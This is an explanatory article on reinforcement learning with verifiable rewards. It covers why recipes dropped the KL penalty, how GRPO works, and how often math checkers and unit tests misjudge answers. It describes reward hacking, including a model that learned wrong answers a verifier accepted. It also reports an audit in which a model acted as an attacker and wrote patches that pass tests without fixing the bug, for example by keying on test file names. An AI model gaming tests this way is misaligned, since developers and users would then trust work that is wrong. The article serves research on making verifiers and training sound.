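# Verifier errors, spurious rewards and the KL penalty in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

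## What is the KL penalty for, and why did reasoning recipes drop it?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model writes a response, a program (the verifier) scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. AI developers use RLVR to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing, often at length, before they answer. *Tülu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name.

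RLVR grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, people compare pairs of responses, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. The language model then trains on those predictions. RLHF normally includes a KL penalty: a term, weighted by a coefficient β, that charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. The reference model is a fixed copy, usually of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions.)

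Many RLVR recipes omit the KL penalty. The clearest justification is that automatic checks, unlike reward models, remain accurate on unfamiliar responses, so keeping the model near its starting point has no benefit. Whether that is right depends on what kinds of errors verifiers make and what a KL penalty could do about them.

### Verifiers for math and code

A math verifier needs little more than an answer key. For the question "What remainder does 2¹⁰ leave on division by 7?", the key contains 2. The program finds the final answer in the response and compares it with the key, ignoring the reasoning. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the reward is 1 if the two answers are equivalent and −1 otherwise. Equivalence can be hard to check because the same number can appear as a fraction, a decimal or an unsimplified root. *DAPO* avoids most of this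 difficulty by using a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the rewritten problem asks for a + b + c.

In coding, the verifier runs the model's program against tests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a large collection of such tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task includes a bug report, the fix that the project's developers accepted, and tests for that fix, and the model has to repair the code. To make sure the tests measured something, DeepSeek kept a task only if the developers' fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

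*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) also counts format checks as verifiable rewards, and allows a language model to judge answers when there is no answer key.

All of these verifiers can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, such as a program that passes every test but crashes on an input that no test covers. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2" and the verifier only compares text. The true reward is what an error-free verifier would give. The training algorithm has no access to it, but researchers estimate it separately to judge how training went.

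### GRPO, step by step

The usual RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" means the model, viewed as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the text so far.

GRPO starts by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, *DAPO* 16. The verifier scores each one, and the algorithm turns the scores r into advantages by comparing them within the group:

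$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the verifier gives two of eight responses a 1 and the other six a 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each accepted response has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If all eight responses had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, which is why *DAPO* filters out such groups.

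For 0/1 rewards, Mroueh writes the same calculation in terms of p, the share of responses that the verifier accepts. An accepted response gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a rejected one gets −√(p/(1−p)). The rarer accepted responses are, the larger the advantage each one gets, even if the verifier is wrong. If a model fails a problem on all sixteen attempts and the verifier mistakenly accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of √15, about 3.9, more than double what a correct response earned in the example above. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this extra weight on very hard and very easy questions as a bias in GRPO. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation (and a separate division by response length), which would reduce the mistaken attempt's advantage to 0.94.

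Next comes the update. The algorithm raises the probabilities of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the others, subject to ratio clipping. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the response was sampled. Each token then contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the objective, so that once ρ passes 1 + ε for a good token, or falls below 1 − ε for a bad one, moving it further earns nothing. A common value of ε is 0.2. The *DAPO* team worked out what this means for rare tokens: one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the reward, whereas for one at 0.9 the ceiling is 1.08, which is no ceiling at all. They raised the upper limit to 0.28 to give rare tokens more room.

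Clipping doesn't limit how far the model can drift over a whole run, because it compares the model only with the version that generated the current batch of responses, and that version is updated with each new batch. If a token's probability rose by the full 20% in each of twenty batches, multiplying by 1.2 each time, it would go from 1% to 38%.

The last term of the GRPO objective subtracts β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference model, which is the model from the start of training. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

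### What the penalty measures

For a prompt q, the divergence of the trained model π from the reference model is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot|q)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(o|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is an average over responses o drawn from the trained model. For each response, we divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, then take the logarithm. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical.

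Suppose the model chooses between two tokens. If the reference model gives each of them 50% and training moves the split to 90/10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the reference model had given the favored token only 1%, the same 90/10 split would produce a divergence of 3.82, about ten times as much. At β = 0.04, the penalties are about 0.015 and 0.15. So the penalty is largest when training favors behavior that the reference model almost never produced, whether that behavior is a good new line of reasoning or a trick that fools the verifier.

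There are too many possible responses to average over, so GRPO estimates the divergence from the tokens it samples. For each token it computes x − ln x − 1, where x is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. In the 50/50 example, this gives 0.14 for the token that now has a 90% probability and 2.39 for the one that now has 10%. Weighted by those probabilities, the average is 0.37, the same as the divergence calculated earlier.

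Methods also differ in where they apply the penalty, though its purpose is the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that classic RLHF subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

### Why training on human preferences needed it

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained a range of summarizing models against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization produced summaries that people liked more. With further optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually, the higher the predicted score, the less people liked the summary. Researchers call this over-optimization. The reward model had limited capacity and had learned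 from a small number of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of summaries, so its scores for unusual summaries were unreliable.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the problem as distribution shift. The reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, but has to score responses from a policy that moves further from that starting point with every update. The paper proposes repeatedly retraining the reward model as the policy changes. The KL penalty avoids this extra work by keeping the policy in the region where the existing reward model is still roughly accurate.

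GRPO's KL penalty comes from this setting. The original experiments in *DeepSeekMath* scored responses with a learned reward model, even though the subject was mathematics, and the paper describes the standard penalty as a way to mitigate over-optimization of that kind of model. RLVR kept the algorithm but replaced the reward model with a verifier, which left open whether the penalty was still needed.

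### The reasons for removing it

Liu and colleagues argued that reasoning models can be trained without the KL penalty. In RLHF, they wrote, the penalty keeps the policy close to the distribution where the reward model is accurate. They argued that rule-based verifiers, which reasoning models usually train on, eliminate this concern about distribution shift. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed for the reference model, and they wrote that it may improve performance. They set β, the penalty's coefficient, to zero throughout.

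*DAPO* gives a different reason for dropping the penalty. A model that learns long reasoning can end up far from where it began, so the team concluded that a restriction meant to keep it close is unnecessary. This is a good argument that the penalty has a drawback, but it doesn't address whether the reward is still accurate once the model has moved. The team dealt with that separately by choosing an answer checker over a reward model, because reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which a model gains reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

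Later recipes drop the KL penalty for various reasons, few of which concern the verifier. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute, calls removal common practice, says it permits less restricted updates, and reports no over-optimization or instability as a result. The institute's earlier *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) kept the penalty, trying β values from 0.03 to 0.1 in RLVR and settling on 0.07 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the 13-billion one. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large Chinese open model, removed the penalty to speed up improvement. *Olmo 3* cites GLM-4.5, an earlier model from the same developers, as a precedent. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because two copies of the model would not fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs.

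DeepSeek is the main exception. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty and corrects its estimator, whose gradients could become very large for tokens much less likely under the current policy than under the reference model. The report adds that the best strength varies by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained specialist models by GRPO with settings close to its earlier ones, which suggests but does not prove that it kept the penalty. The main model then learned from the specialists' output probabilities in a final stage that replaced the old mixed stage of reinforcement learning. The more recent *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces no new training algorithm and credits essentially all its gains to the scale, diversity and verifiability of the training tasks and environments. If that is correct, the quality of the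 verifiers matters much more than it used to.

### The argument, and where it can break

Put as premises, the case that Liu and colleagues made looks like this:

1. The KL penalty exists to keep the policy where the reward is accurate.
2. A verifier is accurate everywhere.
3. Therefore RLVR does not need the penalty.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But "accurate everywhere" (or "unbiased") can mean several things, and some support the conclusion better than others.

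Taken literally, the second premise means that the verifier makes no errors. Observed reward and true reward are then the same, however far the policy drifts.

It can also mean that the errors are random. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. For example, a test server might randomly reject one correct program in twenty, whatever the program looks like. This verifier makes errors, but as long as it accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones, a model can raise its expected reward only by being correct more often.

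The weakest meaning is that the verifier has no errors that the model can learn to trigger. Under this meaning, some errors may still be systematic, that is, tied to a feature of the prompt or response such as its format or a keyword. For example, a checker might reject all fractions or accept any response containing a certain odd phrase. Systematic false negatives can distort training by steering the model away from a legitimate format. Systematic false positives are a greater worry because they reward wrong answers. They become exploitable when the model produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

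In *DAPO*, each step sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, 8,192 in all. At that rate, a verifier flaw that each response had a one in ten thousand chance of triggering would turn up in most steps. With a chance of one in a billion, it would turn up about once in 120,000 steps, far longer than any ordinary run. Whether a flaw can be exploited therefore depends on both the verifier and the model, and it can change during training. A flaw that the starting model would never have found may come within reach after a thousand steps. This is close to the distribution-shift problem that verifiers were supposed to have removed.

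Unlike a reward model, a rule is not fitted to a sample of responses, so it has no training distribution for the policy to leave. But people still write rules with certain responses in mind. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats learned reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges as proxies for a true reward, any of which a policy may exploit where it is inaccurate. The 2020 summarization work also found over-optimization when optimizing ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts overlapping words and has no learned parts. Mroueh notes that *Tülu 3*, which named RLVR, found reward hacking on verifiable constraints when the KL penalty was weak. Not all verifiers are rules, either. The reasoning rewards in *GLM-5*, which has no KL penalty, come from "judge models or evaluation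 systems", depending on the domain. Math checkers and test suites also have measured error rates well above zero in some cases.

The first premise can fail even with a perfect verifier, because the penalty may do more than protect the reward. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch with GRPO under sparse rewards got worse over time without the penalty. The paper's explanation is that the penalty stabilized repeated updates on the same batch of responses. This result shows that a KL term can matter for reasons unrelated to the verifier's accuracy, but it does not carry over directly to a penalty against a fixed reference model, because the paper's penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the batch.

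If either premise is false, the argument for dropping the penalty loses its support, but that alone doesn't justify keeping it. Keeping it because verifiers err requires evidence that distance from the reference model predicts their errors reasonably well. Ackermann and colleagues doubt that this distance is the best thing to constrain, since doing so also limits how much the policy can learn, and they look for ways to directly favor regions where the reward is accurate. Exploiting a serious verifier flaw may take only a small change from the reference model, which a modest penalty would barely discourage, while learning a sound new method of proof may take a large one.

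## How often do math checkers and unit tests give the wrong verdict?

On widely used math datasets, rule-based checkers reject roughly one correct answer in ten and accept very few wrong ones. Test suites for code mostly err by passing wrong programs. Estimates of the share of accepted programs that are wrong range from under 1% to over 40%, partly because researchers use different standards for calling a program wrong.

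### How a math checker works

Suppose the answer key for a probability question contains "1/2" and the model answers "0.5". Math prompts usually ask the model to put its final answer in a box with a command from LaTeX, a markup language for formulas. A rule-based checker then takes three steps.

A math checker first extracts the answer, typically by copying whatever is in the last box. A response that gives the right answer without a box fails at this step unless the checker has a fallback. *Tülu 3* found that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

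Next the checker normalizes the answer and the key, then compares them. Normalizing might mean deleting spaces and dollar signs, dropping units, and converting different ways of typing a fraction to a single form. A checker that compares text rejects "0.5" when the key is "1/2", while one that converts both to numbers accepts it. A symbolic checker subtracts one expression from the other and accepts the answer if the difference simplifies to zero, which also works for √8 and 2√2.

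Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested these steps without anyone marking answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 answer keys in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. A checker that rejects such a rewrite has made a false negative. Xin ran four checkers: two configurations of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library, a text normalizer descended from *DeepSeekMath*, and a cascade that compares answers as exact text, then as numbers, then with symbolic algebra.

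The share of rewrites accepted ranged from 53.8% for Math-Verify's plain-expression configuration to 95.2% for the text normalizer. Math-Verify's default configuration accepted 79.9% and the cascade 87.3%. The text normalizer's lead is mostly an artifact of the scoring, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle. The normalizer isn't meant to handle sets or unreduced fractions such as 2/4, and it rejected all of them. Counting them would lower its share to about 87%, level with the cascade.

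When answers were converted between fractions and decimals, such as "1/2" to "0.5", the text normalizer rejected 25.4% of the rewrites and plain-expression Math-Verify rejected 19.1%. Many failures came from formatting rather than mathematics. Both Math-Verify configurations accepted ½ written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Changes to whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the default configuration's failures, partly because they made up about half of all the rewrites. The default configuration rejected 37.2% of them, almost the same rate as for rewritten sets (37.5%), which were much rarer in the audit.

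The cascade crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the correct rewrites and rejected none of the rest. If the training code scores a crash as zero, the model is penalized as if its answer were wrong.

The cascade was also the only one of the four to accept answers that were off by one. Its numerical step allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the key was 10,000 or more and rejected every one when the key was smaller. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000. In training, this flaw would mostly reward near misses, such as a small slip in a counting problem with a large answer.

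Xin's percentages don't estimate how often a checker errs in training, because models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions. For example, few models end a boxed answer with a line break. To measure error rates on real responses, someone has to mark those responses.

### Correct answers that math checkers reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for three popular rule-based checkers. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to decide whether each answer matched the key. Two people separately marked 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The table gives each checker's recall, which is the share of correct responses it accepted. The responses came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the largest reasoning model in the study. The last column comes from a separate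 test on questions from science and other fields.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Averaged over the four math sets, the Verl checker, which mainly compares text, rejected about 14% of correct responses (recall 0.86), and the other two rejected about 7% to 8% (recall 0.92 to 0.93). On the general science questions, where answers are more varied, the checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of correct responses. The rejected answers included 45° where the key had π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where it had the symbol for "n choose 4".

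Precision, the share of accepted responses that were correct, was at least 0.99 on all four math sets. Precision also depends on how often the model is right, so this doesn't mean that the checker accepts only 1% of wrong answers. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 responses, the checker accepts 9 of the 10 correct ones and about 10 of the 990 wrong ones. More than half of the rewarded responses are then wrong, and GRPO gives rare accepted responses the largest advantages. Real rule-based checkers may well accept fewer than 1% of wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

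In a much larger audit, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined only rejected answers. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and the team kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but were rejected by the Prime Verifier, another common rule-based checker. Two language models then re-marked these responses, and the team counted a false negative only if both judged the answer correct. They found 87,000 false negatives, or 38.5% of these rejections. When they checked 200 of the false negatives by hand, they disagreed with one.

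The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, whereas a false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that were rejected. The wording of the paper's abstract makes the two easy to confuse. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, and the checker rejected about 226,000, so it accepted at most about 774,000. Even if all of those were correct, the 87,000 correct responses it rejected would make its false-negative rate about 10%, so the true rate is at least about that high, in line with what Huang and colleagues measured.

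The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, such as "odd" where the key had "any odd number of participants". Formatting came second and notation third. For example, the checker could reject "k < −5" where the key gave the interval (−∞, −5). Whether other cases count as false negatives depends on how strict one wants to be. The list of types includes rounded answers that some teachers would mark wrong, such as 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%. Xin's rewrites avoid this ambiguity, but they cannot include answers whose correctness depends on what the question meant.

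If the answer key is wrong, even a checker that works perfectly will reject the right answer and reward a particular wrong one. An incomplete key has a milder effect, causing the checker to reject some correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels, and found that 16.4% of them were correct. They had been marked wrong because of incomplete keys or failed equivalence checks.

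### Wrong programs that pass their tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the task is to return the largest product of any two numbers in a list, and the model's program multiplies the two largest numbers. For the list −10, −9, 1, it returns −9 instead of 90. But the program passes every test that uses only positive numbers, so adding more of those tests would not expose the mistake.

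If the tests were random samples of possible inputs, adding more would quickly expose faulty programs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs would have about a 90% chance of passing ten tests, but only a 0.03% chance of passing 800. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, expanded the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems from OpenAI that was then a standard benchmark. Gupta and Joshi report that models' measured success rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, and that 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions had errors.

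Extra tests also reject some correct programs. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of an untrained base model's samples that an extended suite rejected. When researchers inspected such cases, only about half of the programs were wrong.

Reasoning models now also train on larger bug-repair tasks, like those in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 such tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from bug reports in real Python projects. For each task, Rajan had a language model try to write a patch that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan gave the model the bug report, the tests the patch had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix. If a patch passed, Rajan ran both it and the developers' fix on further inputs and counted the task as hackable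 if the results differed.

With Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One patch applied its change only when the file names matched those in the test. (The audit's first version, which Gupta and Joshi cite, gave about 28.5% for the weaker attacker, but three of its 14 hackable tasks passed only with the correct fix.)

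These figures are high partly because code that behaves differently from the developers' fix is not always wrong. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report described, the rates fell to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacker also saw part of the solution, which a model in training does not. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5 made 32.0% of tasks hackable, or 10.2% on the stricter count. The sample is small, with 49 tasks from two projects.

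The attack results measure how many tasks *can* reward a wrong patch. For training, it is more useful to know how often ordinary attempts earn reward with a wrong patch. Rajan estimated this from published training data for a coding model, which included only attempts that had passed their tests. Of 873 such patches that were not identical to the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on an input that the bug report described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these and judged most of the differences harmless, leaving 6.9% of the 873 as wrong. One of the wrong patches removed a login system's check for a secure connection. The share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviewed the patches, and no person labeled any of the cases. The same method gave 5.4% for a second training set and 2.3% for a third.

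Estimates of how often tests pass incorrect code vary a great deal with the standard of proof. On DeepSWE, a 2026 coding benchmark, Rajan called a passing patch wrong only if it gave a different result on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed that it was wrong. By that standard, 0.9% of 1,344 patches were wrong. TestJack, another auditing system, writes new tests for requirements that a patch may have missed and keeps the tests that the reference solution passes. It refuted 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and attempts, so the difference in methods doesn't explain the whole gap, and neither number is a definitive false-positive rate for DeepSWE's tests.

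### Why the errors go in different directions

An answer checker rejects any response it can't match to the key, so gaps in its rules cause false negatives. Test suites usually make the opposite error, false positives, because they accept any program that passes every test, including programs with bugs the tests don't cover. Making an answer checker more lenient or a test suite stricter reduces its usual error but risks the other. For example, the numerical tolerance that lets Xin's cascade accept rounded decimals also lets it accept 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000.

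Tests reject correct programs when they check something the task never specified, such as the exact wording of an error message, or when they contain bugs. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which the tests for at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions. Those tasks were not a typical sample, but the result shows that human-written tests can reject correct programs at a high rate.

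Tests written by language models often give the wrong verdict. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write additional tests to block the wrong patches that the attacker had found. Of 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the developers' own correct fix. The ones that Rajan examined had mundane bugs, such as importing from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of the documented behavior. Running each new test on a known correct solution filters these out, but some of the remaining tests still accepted wrong patches. A language model judge had ruled that certain remaining tests blocked a wrong patch, and Rajan could check 42 of these rulings by running the test. In 16 of them, the test accepted the wrong patch.

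Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier errs by accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type. A rule that checks only a proxy for the real task can be as permissive as a weak test suite. A formal proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may be easier than the original problem if the translation was unfaithful. Language models used as judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers, and very short strings can fool many of them, but one math reward model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

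Liu and colleagues dropped the KL penalty with rule-based verifiers in mind, and in math these verifiers rarely accept wrong answers. The argument for dropping the penalty is weaker for code, where the typical verifier error is to reward a wrong program.

### What better math checkers gained in training

False negatives can still slow training. If the checker rejects every correct response in a group, the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. When Xu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 difficult questions, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all responses on average. At one point early in training, it found no correct response for half of the prompts, while the language models that re-marked the responses found none for only 35%.

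The proposed remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers the rule-based checker has rejected. It cannot overturn an acceptance, so it can only remove false negatives or add false positives. Using it added 6% to the cost of training. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Most of that gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the team built from questions whose answers are hard to check. Scores there rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Those results may understate the benefit because the Prime Verifier graded them. A model trained with TinyV could use answer formats that earn reward in training but that the Prime Verifier marks wrong in the evaluation.

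Huang and colleagues tried a similar hybrid, in which a small reasoning model rechecked the answers that Math-Verify rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with no KL penalty and compared the best checkpoint of each run. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 57.3% with the hybrid and 55.0% with the rules alone, but the hybrid increased training time by 25.7%. In a separate experiment on general science questions, a hybrid with a different model gained 3.6 points. That gain is small given that the rule-based checker had been rejecting over half of the correct answers. When the checker accepts two of four correct responses in a group, training still favors correct answers, so halving recall does not halve what the model learns.

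More accurate checking does not reliably produce a better model. xVerify is a family of small models trained to judge directly whether an answer matches the key. According to Gupta and Joshi, it is far more accurate than Math-Verify when the two mark the same answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Huang and colleagues had a better result with an xVerify model in their hybrid. The model they trained with it scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school contest, compared with 15.3% with the rule-based checker. They also fine-tuned their own verifier, raising its average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. Training with it gained just 0.6 points over the rules alone, because the model being trained learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

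Another way to reduce false negatives is to avoid questions that are hard to check, as *DAPO* did by rewriting answers as integers. This may narrow what the model learns. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly simple, it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math. When they used the same checker but trained on questions that were harder to verify, it scored 58.6%. Half of that benchmark came from the same collection as the harder training questions, which could account for some of the difference.

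### Why these rates can change during training

Most of these audits used a fixed set of responses, whereas in training the responses change with the model, for several reasons.

Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify's recall was lower for long-reasoning models, 0.92 on average, than for weaker ones. They explain that only the stronger models solve the harder problems, which have more complicated answers that Math-Verify's rules handle badly. If a model improves in the same way during training, the checker's false-negative rate could rise even if the checker stays the same.

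Training also selects for whatever the verifier accepts. This should reduce some false negatives, since a model can learn which formats earn reward. For example, Gupta and Joshi mention a model that learned to add the box that Math-Verify looks for. The same selection increases false positives if the model finds a pattern that triggers them. A more capable model can find more ways to exploit the same tests. The stronger of Rajan's two attackers found more than twice as many hackable tasks as the weaker one.

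The largest measured shift was in a verifier that judges responses without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong responses it accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the responses became stronger. This is presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible. The result comes from outside reinforcement learning, and a checker with an answer key should be less likely to accept plausible mistakes. The survey treats a similar decline in checkers with a key as a hypothesis.

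The direct evidence from training is more reassuring for rule-based checkers. Huang and colleagues trained a model without a KL penalty, using Math-Verify alone for the reward, and had GPT-4o re-mark 1,000 problems at each checkpoint. The two rewards stayed close throughout the run. Xu and colleagues found that about half of prompts had received at least one false negative by the end of training, and they suggest that false negatives accumulate. This share is cumulative and can't fall, so its rise doesn't show that the checker was getting worse.

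Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during ordinary training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted responses. A rising reward could mean that the model is solving more problems or that more of its wrong answers are being accepted. Their proposed correction relies on audits, which are separate checks of whether responses are correct. Gupta and Joshi likewise recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training.

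## What happens to training when the errors are random?

Random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it, provided the verifier accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones. In theory, the model then learns more slowly but eventually reaches the same accuracy. Experiments support the prediction of slower learning better than the prediction of equal final accuracy. The theory also leaves out a common kind of error, in which the verifier makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular question.

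### How errors shrink the signal

Let a be the verifier's false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses it accepts, and b its false-negative rate, the share of correct responses it rejects. A wrong response then earns a on average, and a correct one earns 1 − b. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, combine the two cases in one formula, where r* is the true reward (1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one):

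$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r^*$$

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share c of the responses is correct, that mean is a + (1 − a − b)c on average. The a cancels, which leaves

$$(1 - a - b)(r^* - c)$$

A perfect verifier would give r* − c, so random errors multiply the average signal by 1 − a − b, which is Youden's index, J. For example, J is 0.7 when a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. J is zero if the verifier accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong ones more often. The rule-based math checkers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected about 7% to 14% of correct answers and accepted very few wrong ones, so their J was roughly 0.86 to 0.93.

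Unlike Dr. GRPO, standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ = √(q(1−q)) and q is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts.

Because of σ, the same verifier can do more harm on hard problems than J suggests. For the verifier with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the gap between correct and wrong responses is 1.41 on a problem that the model solves half the time, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. This 30% loss is about what a J of 0.7 implies. On a problem that the model solves only 10% of the time, the gap is 1.86 instead of 3.33, a loss of 44%.

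All of this applies on average. Within a single group, a few wrong verdicts can easily give wrong responses higher advantages than correct ones. Training works only because such reversals tend to cancel out over many groups.

### Two verifiers on MATH-500

Cai and colleagues compared two verifiers on answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to the 500 problems in MATH-500. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. One problem asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. Qwen copied the sum incorrectly and printed a long series of empty answer boxes, which the language model verifier accepted as correct.

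The rule checker gave false negatives on 10.4% of the 500 answers. The language model gave false negatives on 16.2% of them and false positives on 33.6%. Gupta and Joshi repeat these percentages as if they were error rates. If they were, J would be 1 − 0.104 = 0.896 for the rule checker and 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 for the language model, and both verifiers would be usable.

But error rates must be calculated separately for correct and wrong answers. If half of the 500 answers were correct, the rule checker's b would be 52/250, or 0.208, and its J would be 0.79. The language model's b would be 0.324 and its a would be 0.672, so its J would be 0.004, barely better than random guessing. With these counts, the language model's J could not exceed about 0.035, whatever share of the answers was correct.

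The rule checker also gave better results in training. When Cai and colleagues used a language model's verdicts directly as the reward, all four models they trained reached lower average accuracy on six math benchmarks than with the rule checker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 25.2% to 29.6%, compared with 41.1% under the rule checker, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% to 8.7%. The three models built on Qwen still improved, which would not be expected with a J near zero, but some Qwen models also improve when the reward is random.

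### The theory: slower, with the same destination

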